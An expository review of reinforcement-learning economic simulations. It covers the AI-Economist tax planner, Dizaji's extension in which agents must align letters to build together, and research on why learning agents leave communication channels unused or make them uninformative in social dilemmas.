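- Promise-keeping: a promise changes the speaker's own choice if breaking it feels wrong, and it changes the listener's choice if the listener knows this. The commitment can outlast the conversation, which may be part of the reason why groups in the token game kept their gains after the chat closed.
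- Social pressure: participants in the token game used the chat to scold people they saw as free-riders, and when they fined somebody, the main reason they gave was a broken agreement. Pressure can also do harm. DeCaro and colleagues found that groups which relied mainly on praise kept cooperating better after the chat ended, while shaming and threats backfired unless the group had made its decisions democratically.

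## The AI-Economist economy and where its dilemmas lie

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built the simulation that Dizaji later extended. They wanted to find taxes that make incomes more equal without discouraging too much work, and to test them on agents that change their behaviour in response. They revised the work in a 2022 paper, also called *The AI Economist*, with more maps and groups of up to ten agents. The agents can help or harm one another through taxes, trade and the space they take up, but the wood and stone they harvest grow back in a way that rules out the classic tragedy of the commons.

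### Gathering, trading and building

Either four agents share a 25-by-25 grid or ten agents share a 40-by-40 grid. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps. At each step an agent sees the 11-by-11 block of squares around it, its own coins, materials and skills, the state of the market and the current tax rates. It then picks one of 50 actions: four moves, 44 kinds of trade order, building, or doing nothing.

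An agent collects a unit of wood or stone by stepping onto a source square that holds one. It can use one unit of each to build a house on the square where it stands. An agent earns between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on its building skill. These coins come from outside the simulated economy, and Zheng and colleagues think of them as what a wider market would pay for that agent's houses. In the 2020 version, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house.

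Agents trade through an order book. A bid is an offer to buy one unit of wood or stone at a price from 0 to 10 coins, and an ask is an offer to sell one. An order stays open until another order matches it or 50 steps have passed. When a bid is at least as high as an ask, the market carries out the trade at the older order's price. If two agents ask 3 and 7 coins for a stone and a third then bids 8, the third buys the cheaper stone for 3.

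With trade, the agents learned to divide the work into roles that nobody had programmed. In a typical episode without taxes, one of the two least skilled agents collected only wood and the other only stone, and both sold what they collected. The most skilled agent bought materials and built. The remaining agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

### Rewards and taxes

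An agent's utility rises with its coins, C, and falls with the labour it has done so far, L:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23.

An agent's reward at each step is the change in u. Because η is above zero, each extra coin adds less utility than the last, about 0.35 units for an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 for an agent with 1,000. In the 2020 settings, building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, moving or gathering takes 0.21, and placing an order takes 0.05. An agent with 100 coins must therefore earn about 6 coins from a house to make up for the labour of building it, and an agent with 1,000 must earn about 10. An agent with low skill eventually stops building even if it pays no tax.

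Each episode contains ten tax periods of 100 steps. At the start of a period, a further learning agent, the planner, sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points. An agent's income, z, is the change in its coins over the period, so buying materials lowers it. The tax is

T(z) = Σⱼ τⱼ × (the part of z that falls in bracket j),

where τⱼ is the rate for bracket j. The first bracket ends at 9.7 coins and the second at about 39.5. If their rates are 10 and 20 per cent, an agent that earns 30 coins pays 0.97 on the first 9.7 and 4.06 on the rest, or about 5 coins in total. At the end of the period, the simulation divides all the revenue equally among the N agents, and each finishes with

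z − T(z) + (1/N) Σⱼ T(zⱼ),

where the sum now runs over all agents.

The planner has a reward of its own. In one version it is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − (N/(N − 1)) × G, where G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Cᵢ)

is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when all agents have the same number of coins and 0 when one agent has them all. Suppose four agents have 50, 50, 100 and 200 coins. Equality is 0.58 and the planner scores 233. If all four had 75, total output would be a quarter lower but the score would be 300. In the other version, the planner maximizes a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with weights proportional to 1/Cᵢ, so that a gain for a poor agent counts for more.

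### Training the agents and the planner together

Zheng and colleagues call the method two-level reinforcement learning because the agents learn to do well under the taxes while the planner learns to set better ones. Both use PPO. Training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. An untrained agent is also likely to work hard, earn little and learn to do nothing as a result.

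Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties one at a time. They first trained the agents for 50 million steps without taxes, while slowly raising the penalty for labour. They then trained the agents and planner together for another billion steps. The highest permitted tax rate rose gradually to 100 per cent, and a bonus for randomness kept the planner's early choices close to chance, so the agents learned to cope with many taxes before the planner settled on any. The planner's score fell while taxes were phased in and began to rise only after about 30 million steps.

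All the agents share a single policy network. They still behave differently because each feeds the network its own observations and keeps its own memory of the episode. Sharing speeds up training because what one agent learns is immediately available to the rest. Training still reinforces each agent's actions according to that agent's reward alone, so sharing the network does not give agents an incentive to increase each other's rewards.

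### How well the learned taxes worked

Zheng and colleagues (2020) mainly compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. In a simple economy with a single decision per agent, where the formula should be right, the planner's rates were nearly the same. In the full economy, the researchers reported that equality times productivity was 16 per cent higher under the planner than under the Saez tax. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

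The 2022 figures were lower, at 12 per cent with four agents and 8.6 per cent with ten, but they come from a fairer comparison. The first study estimated the response to taxes from the agents' past incomes. For the second, the researchers tried a range of values for this response in the Saez formula and kept the one that gave the best result. That value was about 3, whereas a regression on the simulated incomes gave about 0.87. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this gap to trade, since the formula assumes that one agent's response to a tax does not affect the others.

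Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting points, and can produce poor policies with no sign of failure. The tax results are fairly robust to starting points. Zheng and colleagues used ten seeds on the main map and five on the others, and runs with the same map and objective produced similar tax schedules. Settings are more of a concern, because the researchers tuned skills and labour costs until incomes roughly resembled those in the United States. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, a review that shares one author with the original work, point out that results from simulated data are only as valid as the model is plausible. Zheng and colleagues also did not consider their taxes ready for real use.

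### Why overharvesting does no lasting damage

At the start of each time step, every empty source square refills with a fixed probability. Zheng and colleagues set it at 0.01, and *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the revised version, lists the same value. An emptied square therefore takes 100 steps on average to refill, regardless of how much wood or stone is left nearby.

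In the AI-Economist, if a share d of the source squares is full, each source square produces on average 0.01 × (1 − d) units per step. Production is highest when d is zero, whereas in the token game with people it was highest when half the grid was full. Leaving materials on the ground is therefore a waste, because a full square produces nothing more until agents empty it. A square that agents empty as soon as it refills yields about ten units over an episode.

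Wood and stone are still a common-pool resource, but the agents cannot ruin the stock, however much they harvest. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the commons dilemma as one in which a shared resource replenishes itself at a fixed rate and each user must hold back to keep it stable. Users do need to hold back if the rate is a fixed percentage of the remaining stock, as with fish that breed, but not if the rate is fixed for each empty square, as it is for wood and stone. The agents therefore face no tragedy of the commons that communication could prevent. To test whether communication can prevent one, an experimenter would first have to change the regrowth rule.

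### Taxed work as a public good

The tax system is a more promising place to look for a social dilemma, because it makes building resemble a contribution to a public good. With six agents, the number in Dizaji's version, and a marginal rate of 60 per cent, an agent that earns 10 coins by building a house pays 6 in tax. The simulation splits those 6 coins equally among all six agents, so the builder ends up with 5 coins and each of the others gets 1 without doing any of the work. In general, with N agents and a marginal rate τ, a builder keeps a share 1 − τ(N − 1)/N of what it earns.

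Whether this is a dilemma depends on the cost of the work. Suppose every agent has about 100 coins, so that the labour of building is worth about 6 coins, and ignore the labour of gathering. If each agent can build one house, the gains in coins, after tax and labour, are:

| Number of agents that build | Gain for each builder | Gain for each non-builder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
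| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | – |

Building is a social dilemma in Dawes's strict sense because an agent does one coin better by not building, whatever the others do, yet each of the six gains 4 coins if they all build and nothing if none does.

The dilemma exists only when the labour of building a house that earns 10 coins is worth between 5 and 10 coins. Below 5, each agent would build despite the tax, and above 10, nobody should build at all. With the 2020 labour costs, an agent that earns 10 coins per house is in this range when it has very roughly 40 to 900 coins. An agent that earns 22 coins per house keeps 11 after tax, so with 100 coins it builds despite the tax. Skilled agents may also prefer a world without taxes to one in which everybody works hard and shares the proceeds.

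The shared network does not solve the problem. An agent would build if it reasoned that the others run the same policy and so will build whenever it does, because it would then compare a payoff of 4 when all build with 0 when none do. The learning algorithm does not make this comparison. When one agent builds, the other five receive a coin each, but the update credits those coins to whatever the five were doing at the time.

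The experiments suggest that agents respond to this incentive. Productivity was always highest without taxes. In runs with flat taxes, total income rose by about 0.87 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the share of income that agents kept. If this relationship holds at a tax rate of 60 per cent, total income is about 55 per cent lower than without taxes. Not all of that is a loss to the group, because agents that build less also save labour. But the table leaves out a further loss. Zheng and colleagues found that under higher taxes on large incomes, the most skilled agent bought fewer materials, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their own incomes were too low for the higher taxes to apply to them.

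The planner creates this dilemma, unlike the dirty river in Cleanup, and can weaken it by lowering the rate, though this reduces equality. The agents might also be able to reduce it themselves. A promise to build is not credible in a single period, for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma, but an episode has ten periods. Suppose all six agents build as long as everyone built in the previous period, and stop permanently once someone does not. A free-rider then gains 5 instead of 4 in one period, and 0 in every period after that. By the formula for grim trigger, the threat deters free-riding if agents weight the next period by at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 0) = 0.2. The discount factor in these experiments is 0.998 per step, or about 0.82 per tax period, so the agents are patient enough.

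The agents also have some of the information they need to sustain cooperation. Each one sees a sorted list of the previous period's incomes, without names. It can tell that somebody earned little but not who, so the agents can make a collective threat but can't punish the culprit. The fixed end of the episode weakens that threat. Nobody can retaliate after the tenth period, so a perfectly rational agent would not build in that period or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. Cooperation may not unravel so completely among agents that learn by trial and error. If it doesn't, a message could help them settle on cooperating, but it would have to overcome the simpler habit of not building.

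The agents did learn another way to shortchange each other. Under some tax schedules, those with high incomes alternated between periods of high and low earnings to lower their taxes. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 120 in total, while one that earns 200 and then nothing pays 80. The other agents lose their share of the 40 coins in tax that the second agent avoids. This is selfish but not a social dilemma in itself, because it moves coins between agents without reducing the total. If identical agents all did it equally, none would be worse off.

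### Crowding and blocking

Agents also get in each other's way when they gather. Suppose they visit each source square at random, once every 100 steps on average. The square is then full half the time, so one more visit brings the visitor half a unit on average. But it adds only a quarter of a unit to the group's total, because half of what the visitor finds would otherwise have gone to another agent. Each agent thus has a reason to gather somewhat more than is best for the group. Trained agents can see nearby squares and should waste fewer trips than this, but when two head for the same log, one still wastes the trip. This competition wastes labour but doesn't slow the wood's regrowth.

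Dividing up the map would reduce the waste, much as private plots did for the people in the token game. The agents' specialization already reduces some of it, since an agent that collects only wood does not compete with one that collects only stone.

Houses cause a different problem. In the 2020 version, they stood until the end of the episode and other agents could not cross them, so an agent could in principle wall off the best sources of wood and stone. Trained agents did not learn to do this, but when Zheng and colleagues had online workers play the game for money, some cut others off from these resources or trapped them in corners.

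The researchers think this was partly because people could not trade. They had removed the market from the human version after failing to find an interface that was easy enough to use. Their explanation is plausible, because an agent that depends on buying stone from its neighbours loses if they cannot reach any, while a player without a market has little to lose by shutting the others out. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of trade, since the human version differed in other ways, including free movement and gathering. It also does not show whether talking would have stopped the blocking, because the researchers told participants not to communicate.

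### Bids and asks as binding messages

Dizaji notes that the trained agents in the original AI-Economist also have no means of communication, meaning they cannot send each other free messages. But they learn a good deal from the order book. Each agent sees how many bids and asks are open at every price, along with recent prices and trades. When bids for stone rise, gatherers can infer that builders are short of it.

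These orders are not cheap talk. Placing one takes a little labour, and an agent cannot bid coins or offer materials that it does not have. Most importantly, an order binds the agent that placed it, which is enough to make a bid of 8 coins for a stone believable. If another agent accepts the price while the order is open, the trade goes through.

The market transfers the coins and the wood or stone at the same time, so neither agent has to trust the other. If buyer and seller had to hand them over in separate actions, every exchange would pose a dilemma like the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent would do better in a single trade by keeping what it had. But agents can use the market only to exchange one unit of wood or stone for coins. They cannot offer to stay out of a neighbour's quarry, or to build a house on condition that the other five build one too.

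## The extension in which agents must agree on names to build together

The order book lets agents commit only to simple exchanges. Dizaji added a way for two agents to build a house together, provided they use the same letters for the materials. Dizaji wanted to find out which kind of government most favours the spread of a shared language, and found that it was one in which a central planner makes all the public decisions. This finding rests on 12 training runs. The experiment did not test whether communication helps learning agents solve social dilemmas, although the paper's abstract begins with the finding that it helps people do so. The agents also did not face a tragedy of the commons.

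### Who decides how to spend the taxes

The extended economy has six agents and four materials. A red house takes wood and stone, and a blue house takes iron and soil. An agent can build either type alone or with a partner. Joint building takes more labour but earns more coins per house, because it has a higher building skill. The materials are scattered at random over the map, and the planner can see the whole map, unlike the planner in the original.

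Taxes now also affect how fast materials appear. Somebody ranks the four materials, which can be done in 24 ways, and the tax revenue goes into planting or extracting them according to that ranking. The planner sets the tax rates in every case, but three governing systems differ in who does the ranking:

- Full-Libertarian: each agent ranks the materials, and its own taxes follow its own ranking.
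- Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian: the agents vote by submitting rankings, and the planner combines them and spends all the revenue accordingly.
- Full-Utilitarian: the planner chooses the ranking itself, and the agents have no vote.

The planner combines votes by a Borda count. With four materials, first place is worth three points, second place two and third place one. Suppose three agents rank wood first, then stone, iron and soil; two rank iron first, then stone, soil and wood; and one ranks soil first, then stone, iron and wood. Stone wins with 12 points, although no agent ranked it first, and iron gets 10, wood 9 and soil 5.

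Dizaji also says the planner returns the revenue to the agents in equal shares, as in the original, but doesn't explain how the same coins can be used for both. The rankings may change the rates at which materials appear without using any coins.

Spending on materials looks like a public good, since faster regrowth helps everyone who gathers. But an agent can avoid contributing only by earning less, so the agents mostly disagree about which material to favour. The design also doesn't make regrowth depend on how much the agents leave behind. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes* (Dizaji, 2023) describes a related extension with five agents, three materials and no communication, in which the amounts of material on the map stayed almost constant throughout an episode.

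### How the letters work

Each agent has a language of four letters, one for each material. In the communication extension, the six agents start with these:

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 2 | d | a | b | c |
| 3 | c | d | a | b |
| 4 | b | c | d | a |
| 5 | d | c | b | a |
| 6 | b | a | d | c |

When two agents choose to build a house together, the simulation compares their letters for the two materials it needs. If both letters match, the agents build the house and get a large reward. If not, the simulation corrects one mismatched letter and the agents get a small reward. This goes on until all six languages agree or the episode ends.

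Language alignment is the average number of materials, out of four, for which a pair of agents uses the same letter. For wood, agents 2 and 5 share the letter d, and agents 4 and 6 share b, so two pairs match. Two pairs also match for each of the other materials. That makes 8 matches over 15 pairs, an average of 0.53. This is the lowest possible value, because with six agents and four letters, at least two pairs must match for each material. If the agents had started with the four letters in random order, a pair would have matched on one material on average.

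The eight matches belong to four pairs, and no pair starts out agreeing on both letters needed for the same house. Agents 2 and 5, for example, agree on wood and iron but not on stone or soil. One correction would let them build a red house together, and a different correction would let them build a blue one. A pair with no letters in common needs two corrections to build either type.

Corrections can also undo earlier agreement. Suppose agent 1 uses the letter a for wood, agents 2 and 5 use d, and the simulation corrects agents 1 and 5 when they try to build a red house. If agent 1 adopts d, it agrees with agents 2 and 5, and the total number of matches rises from 8 to 10. If agent 5 adopts a instead, it gains a match with agent 1 but loses its match with agent 2, and the total stays at 8.

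Dizaji does not specify which agent gives way. If each is equally likely to, a correction adds exactly one match on average. Suppose p agents use one letter for a material and q use another. When one of the q switches, the group gains p matches and loses q − 1. When one of the p switches, it gains q and loses p − 1. The average of these two net changes is one. Full alignment means 60 matches (four for each of 15 pairs), so getting there from 8 takes 52 corrections on average, though with luck 16 would be enough.

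Dizaji calls this a variant of a signalling game, in which a sender picks a symbol and a receiver must work out what to do. The resemblance is loose, because the agents don't choose their letters and don't have to interpret anyone else's. They can see the languages, but they decide only whether to try building together, and the simulation handles the rest.

One sign of this is that a language can become ambiguous without penalty. If agent 2 adopts "a" for wood, it then uses "a" for both wood and stone. A listener could not tell from that word which material agent 2 had, but the simulation only checks whether two letters are the same. By contrast, the agents in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) learned both their actions and their signals from scratch through reward. They played foraging games that required coordination, for example to pick up high-value targets, and each agent had only partial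 knowledge of the world and of the other agents. A signal was useful only if it changed what another agent did.

### Teachers and students

In the teaching extension, three of the six agents are teachers and three are students. Only the teachers know which materials go together, and only the students can build. The teachers' language is always a, b, c, d, and the students start with the languages of agents 2, 3 and 4 in the table above, so no student shares a letter with a teacher.

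A teacher can teach a student how to build one of the house types. If their letters for its two materials match, they build it together and share a large reward. Otherwise, the simulation changes one of the student's letters to the teacher's and gives a small reward.

Because the teachers' letters never change, corrections are never undone. Each student needs four corrections, so 12 fully align the group, compared with an average of 52 in the communication extension if either partner is equally likely to give way. Twelve is a small number compared with the 6,000 actions that six agents choose in an episode of the original length, 1,000 steps.

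The agents in the teaching extension probably also had fewer alternatives to building together. Dizaji gives the maximum number of actions as 121 with communication and 119 with teaching. Four moves, 88 kinds of trade order, 24 rankings and doing nothing account for 117 in each case. That leaves four building actions in the communication extension, for building each of the two house types alone or with a partner, but only two in the teaching extension. If those two are the joint ones, as the description of teachers and students suggests, agents there could earn from houses only by building with a partner.

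### What happened to the languages

In both extensions, alignment rose faster under the Full-Utilitarian system, where the planner ranked the materials, than under the Full-Libertarian one. The students reached full alignment under all three systems with teaching, but the agents did not reach it under any system with communication, and Dizaji reports that none of them could build together.

The last point doesn't follow from the rule as Dizaji describes it. Two agents need to share only the two letters for one house, so an average below four does not rule out joint houses, and even a single correction could have made one possible. Elsewhere, Dizaji writes as if languages had to agree fully before anyone could build. If that is what the code requires, the large reward was much harder to reach than under the two-letter rule.

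If agents hardly ever tried to build together, that would also explain a lack of joint houses. Dizaji lists as a limitation that the agents very rarely chose to build with a partner when they could build alone. This choice makes sense in the short run. Suppose, using invented numbers because Dizaji gives none, that a solo house is worth 10 to an agent, its share of a joint house is worth 15 and a correction is worth 1. If a pair needs two corrections, each agent earns 2 from the first two attempts, instead of the 20 it would have earned by building alone. The pair must then build four joint houses before each agent is better off overall, or eight if it needs all four corrections. An agent that tries joint building only now and then, with different partners, mostly receives the small rewards for corrections and learns to build alone.

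Dizaji suggests making episodes longer or raising the small reward. Raising the reward would probably produce more alignment, but by rewarding agents directly for corrections. Since letters change only when agents attempt to build together, the alignment score is largely a count of those attempts. With teaching, it is an exact count of the attempts that failed for lack of a shared letter, up to the twelfth. A government that "favours communication" in this experiment is therefore one under which agents choose to build together more often.

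### Why the planner's system came out ahead

Dizaji offers an explanation for the result but labels it speculation. Under the Full-Utilitarian system, agents have no vote. If voting is a way to communicate and coordinate, agents that lack it have more reason to accept the higher cost of building together. A later paper, *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024), makes the stronger claim that the communication channel is the only means of coordination where nobody votes.

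However, voting affects how much iron there will be, whereas building a joint house earns coins. It is hard to see why having a say in the iron supply would make an agent care less about earning coins from a joint house. An agent also can't use a ranking of materials to ask another agent to build with it, although the ranking might hint at which house type it has in mind. Agents in all three systems could also coordinate through the market.

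Another possible explanation is that agents that can't vote have 24 fewer actions to choose from, which presumably leaves 97 in the communication extension instead of 121. An agent that picks at random then chooses one of the two joint building actions 2.1 per cent of the time instead of 1.7 per cent, or about a quarter more often. The same holds for teaching, with 95 actions instead of 119. Trained agents don't act at random, but policy-gradient methods keep some randomness in their choices, and joint building was so rare in the communication extension that a good part of it may have come from remaining exploration. More attempts mean more corrections, so alignment would rise faster under the Full-Utilitarian system even if voting had nothing to do with coordination.

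Dizaji could separate the two explanations by giving agents under that system 24 extra actions that do nothing. If alignment still rose faster, the shorter list of actions could not be the reason.

### Productivity, equality and the poorest agent

Dizaji also compared language alignment with several outcomes, reporting the direction of each correlation but not its size:

| Correlation of language alignment with | Communication extension | Teaching extension |
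|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Positive | Negative |
| Equality | Positive | Positive |
| Income of the poorest agent | Positive | Negative |
| Fitted dislike of being behind others (α) | Almost none | Positive |
| Fitted dislike of being ahead of others (β) | Negative | Positive |

Equality is the only measure whose relationship with alignment has the same sign in both extensions. Productivity fell as alignment rose in the teaching extension, where agents built together, and rose with alignment in the extension where nobody built jointly. If a shared language made a society richer by letting its members build together, productivity should have risen with alignment in the teaching extension.

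The governing systems could produce some of these correlations. In an earlier extension without communication, Dizaji had found higher prosperity and lower equality under the Full-Libertarian system. Alignment also rose more slowly under that system. Pooling runs from all three systems would therefore tend to link alignment with more equality and less productivity, even if language affected neither. The teaching extension shows this pattern. This effect doesn't explain the positive correlation between alignment and productivity in the communication extension. There, agents that gathered more materials may have built more houses alone and also had more chances to attempt joint ones.

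Timing is another possible cause. Dizaji plots alignment over the course of an episode, and in the teaching extension it reached its maximum of four early and stayed there, so it could no longer vary with anything. If the correlations use values from throughout the episode, they mostly compare the start of the episode, when agents had just begun to earn, with the rest.

### Fitting a dislike of inequality

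The last two rows of the table are the basis for the boldest claim in the paper, that a shared language under collectivist government makes agents more averse to being better off than others. The measure comes from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes in both directions. With N people who receive payoffs r, person i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

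The first sum adds up how far i is behind those who got more, and the second adds up how far i is ahead of those who got less. Suppose i gets 10, two others get 15 and three get 5. Averaged over the five others, i is 2 behind and 3 ahead. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, i's utility is 10 − 2 − 1.5 = 6.5.

Hughes and colleagues adapted this formula in 2018 for agents whose rewards arrive at different times. Each agent has a smoothed reward e, which fades over time and goes up whenever the agent earns something:

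eᵗ = γλ · eᵗ⁻¹ + rᵗ,

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how slowly the past fades. An experimenter normally chooses α and β in advance and trains agents on the resulting utility, so that they really do have an incentive to avoid inequality.

Dizaji reversed the procedure. The agents trained on the ordinary reward of the AI-Economist, which depends only on an agent's own coins and labour. Afterwards, Dizaji put that reward on the left-hand side of the formula and the smoothed rewards on the right,

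rᵢ = eᵢ − α × (average amount behind) − β × (average amount ahead),

and searched for the α between 0 and 5 and the β between 0 and 1 that fitted the data best, with λ set at 0.5. The idea was to see whether fairness emerges without anyone building it in.

This fit does not measure fairness. The smoothed reward eᵢ already contains rᵢ, so the two cancel, and what remains is

α × (average amount behind) + β × (average amount ahead) = γλ × (i's own smoothed reward one step earlier).

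The coefficients therefore depend on when the rewards arrive, and an agent that doesn't care about others can still get a high β. Suppose γλ is 0.5 and an agent earns 10 once while the other five earn nothing. In the step when it earns, it is 10 ahead and had no earlier reward, so the equation holds only if β is 0. One step later, its smoothed reward and its lead are both 5, so the equation holds only if β is 1. Every later step also requires β to be 1. A least-squares fit over all the steps gives β = 0.25.

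If two agents earn 10 in the same step, as they might from a joint house, each is ahead of only four of the other five. Its average lead is then a fifth smaller, and the fitted β rises to 0.31, even though neither agent has become more averse to being ahead. In the teaching extension, joint houses became possible once letters matched, so this effect alone could make β rise with alignment.

The smoothing also makes the comparison depend mostly on the last few steps. With λ at 0.5, a reward counts for at most half its original value after one step and about 3 per cent after five. An agent that has just sold a stone can therefore appear better off than one that built ten houses earlier in the episode.

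Even at face value, the results are mixed. The correlation between β and alignment was positive with teaching and negative with communication. Dizaji gives less weight to the negative correlation because full alignment never occurred in those runs, and concludes that the results offer "some evidence" for the claim. An earlier study that used the same kind of fit found the opposite about government, with more moral agents under libertarian systems.

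The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, keeps only the result on language alignment and no longer calls the evidence for it strong. It drops the claims about inequity aversion and the correlation with equality, but Dizaji repeated both in *Incentives to Build Houses*, so the omission was not a retraction.

### Twelve runs

Dizaji ran each combination of two extensions, three governing systems and two planner goals once, for 12 runs in total. The planner's goal was either equality times productivity or the weighted average of utilities. Each curve in the results pools two runs with different planner goals, so the two runs are not repeats of the same experiment with different seeds.

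The main result is that the Full-Utilitarian system did better than the Full-Libertarian one in both extensions. If the systems made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen one time in four. The many time steps in the curves do little to lower that probability, because steps from the same run are not independent evidence. In the body of the paper, Dizaji calls the results tentative and recommends more runs. "Tentative" describes the results better than the original abstract's "strong evidence" does.

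Training was also short, at 5,000 episodes, or 5 million steps if the episodes had the original length. Zheng and colleagues point out that training agents and a planner together is highly unstable, and Dizaji writes that only a very large number of steps could ensure optimal results. Limited computing power ruled that out. The planners may therefore have had more to learn about governing when training stopped, which matters in a comparison of governments.

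Dizaji reports that rewards had levelled off in almost all runs, though less steadily in the communication extension. But rewards would also level off if agents had settled into building alone, even when building together would earn them higher rewards.

No independent replication seems to have appeared. One would be fairly easy to start, because Dizaji released the code for both extensions, including the simulations and the notebooks that produce the plots. But the underlying software is ageing, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the original AI-Economist code as archived and last changed in August 2023. Dizaji's later work instead lets agents trade houses and building skill, and compares them with agents based on language models. In *Evolution of Communication Under Libertarian and Utilitarian Governing Systems*, a talk on the three earlier extensions, Dizaji described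 them as small steps and said that simulations able to predict a society's future were still far off.

### Why more runs would not settle the question about dilemmas

Running more seeds could establish which government produces more joint building, but not whether communication resolves a social dilemma. The experiment varies the governing system and treats communication as an outcome. All 12 runs also have the naming rule, so there are no runs without it for comparison.

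Adding runs without the naming rule would not help much either, because the rule itself creates the problem. In the commons experiments with people, participants had a problem when they could not talk, and talking helped them solve it. If Dizaji removed the naming rule but kept joint building, any two agents with the right materials could build together from the first step. The comparison could only show how much the need to agree on letters holds them back.

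Agreeing on letters is also a pure coordination problem, and the choice between solo and joint building is at most a stag hunt. An agent can't profit from a partner's cooperation while refusing its own in either case, because the simulation rewards both partners when they build. A student can't exploit its teacher either, because in this version it needs a teacher for every house. If it could build alone after its lessons, it might stop sharing the reward, and a teacher might then prefer not to teach.

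The wider economy does contain conflicts of interest, such as the temptation to live off other agents' taxes, but the letters can't help with those. The simulation sets the letters, so an agent can't use them to promise that it will work under a high tax rate, to complain about another agent that doesn't, or to lie. To test whether communication helps, an experimenter would have to let the agents choose their own signals before each tax period, at tax rates where each does better by leaving the building to the others, and compare the houses they build with and without those signals.

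## Why learning agents often leave a free channel unused

Dizaji's agents could not choose their letters because the simulation corrected them by rule. Agents that can choose their own symbols often don't use them. In several experiments from 2018 and 2019, agents that learned only from a game's ordinary reward did no better with a free channel than without one.

Garrido-Merchán points out that game theorists ask whether agents that had a code would have reason to keep sending informative messages, while reinforcement-learning researchers ask whether training would lead them to a code at all. Agents may never find a code even when their interests are identical, and if their interests conflict, they may find one and then make it useless by misleading each other. Researchers have found ways to get agents to communicate, but most of these change what the agents learn from, and few experiments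 have tried them in a social dilemma.

### How agents learn to ignore each other

A sender's symbols are almost random at first, so the listener learns to ignore them. After that, the sender's reward doesn't depend on which symbol it sends, so its updates don't favor any symbol.

Chance often fails to break the deadlock. If the sender happened to favour one symbol in one situation, the listener could start to respond, which would give the sender a reason to favour that symbol more. But *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the listener has a single best action without messages, it should stick to that action until the messages are informative enough to make another action better.

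Suppose the world is in state A with probability 0.7 and in state B otherwise, and the listener earns a point for naming the right state. It can earn 0.7 on average by always naming A. Suppose also that the sender happens to send symbol 1 with probability 0.6 in state A and 0.4 in state B, and symbol 2 otherwise. State A is still more likely after symbol 2 (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, against 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B), so the listener should name A after either symbol. The symbols don't help the listener until those two probabilities are more extreme than 0.7 and 0.3. If both states were equally likely, any difference between them would help.

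Designers often make the problem worse by adding a bonus for randomness, which keeps agents exploring but also pulls the sender back towards random symbols.

Eccles and colleagues demonstrated the deadlock in a game with no conflict of interest. The sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols. The listener saw the symbol and a second digit, and had to name the sum of the two digits. Both earned a point if the answer was right. None of the 50 training runs produced useful communication, and the agents ended with an average reward of 0.1, which is what a listener gets by guessing the sender's digit.

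Some researchers avoid the deadlock by passing the learning signal through the channel, so that the listener's errors adjust the sender's network. In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) note that this turns the agents into a single large network. Results from this method are therefore little evidence of what separate, self-interested agents would learn.

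### How a conflict of interest undoes a code

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, the listener has come to cooperate more often after symbol 1. The sender earns more when the listener cooperates, whatever the sender does, so training makes it send symbol 1 before defecting as well as before cooperating. The symbol soon carries no information about the sender's move. The listener also earns less by cooperating than by defecting, so it learns to defect after symbol 1 too.

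In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) gave two learning agents a free channel in a prisoner's dilemma where each received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The agents averaged 1.00, and their messages were unrelated to their moves. They also left the channel unused in a game where one prefers the opera and the other a fight, but both gain by choosing the same event, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. When the payoffs never change, each agent can adapt to what the other usually does without messages.

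*Emergent Communication under Competition*, a 2021 paper, varied how far the interests of a sender and a receiver diverged. Agents with standard learning algorithms communicated when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a sender can convey fewer distinct messages to a receiver the further their interests diverge.

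Later theoretical work suggests that a learning sender can remain informative even when no code is stable. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) put a sender trained by Q-learning into Crawford and Sobel's game, with a rational receiver who always knows the sender's current policy. They proved that when sender and receiver want the same thing, any stable result of learning captures at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication in their baseline setting, even if the sender starts out babbling. Unlike the listener in the digit game, their receiver does not have to learn and answers on a continuous scale, so even a slight pattern in the messages shifts her answer.

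When the sender wants higher answers than the receiver does, it gains by using the message that currently stands for a slightly higher number. The receiver then discounts that message, the sender switches to a higher message again, and the meanings of the messages never settle. In simulations, the messages for the highest numbers merged into one, while those for lower numbers stayed nearly distinct even as their meanings kept shifting. Both parties did better than in the best equilibrium Crawford and Sobel found.

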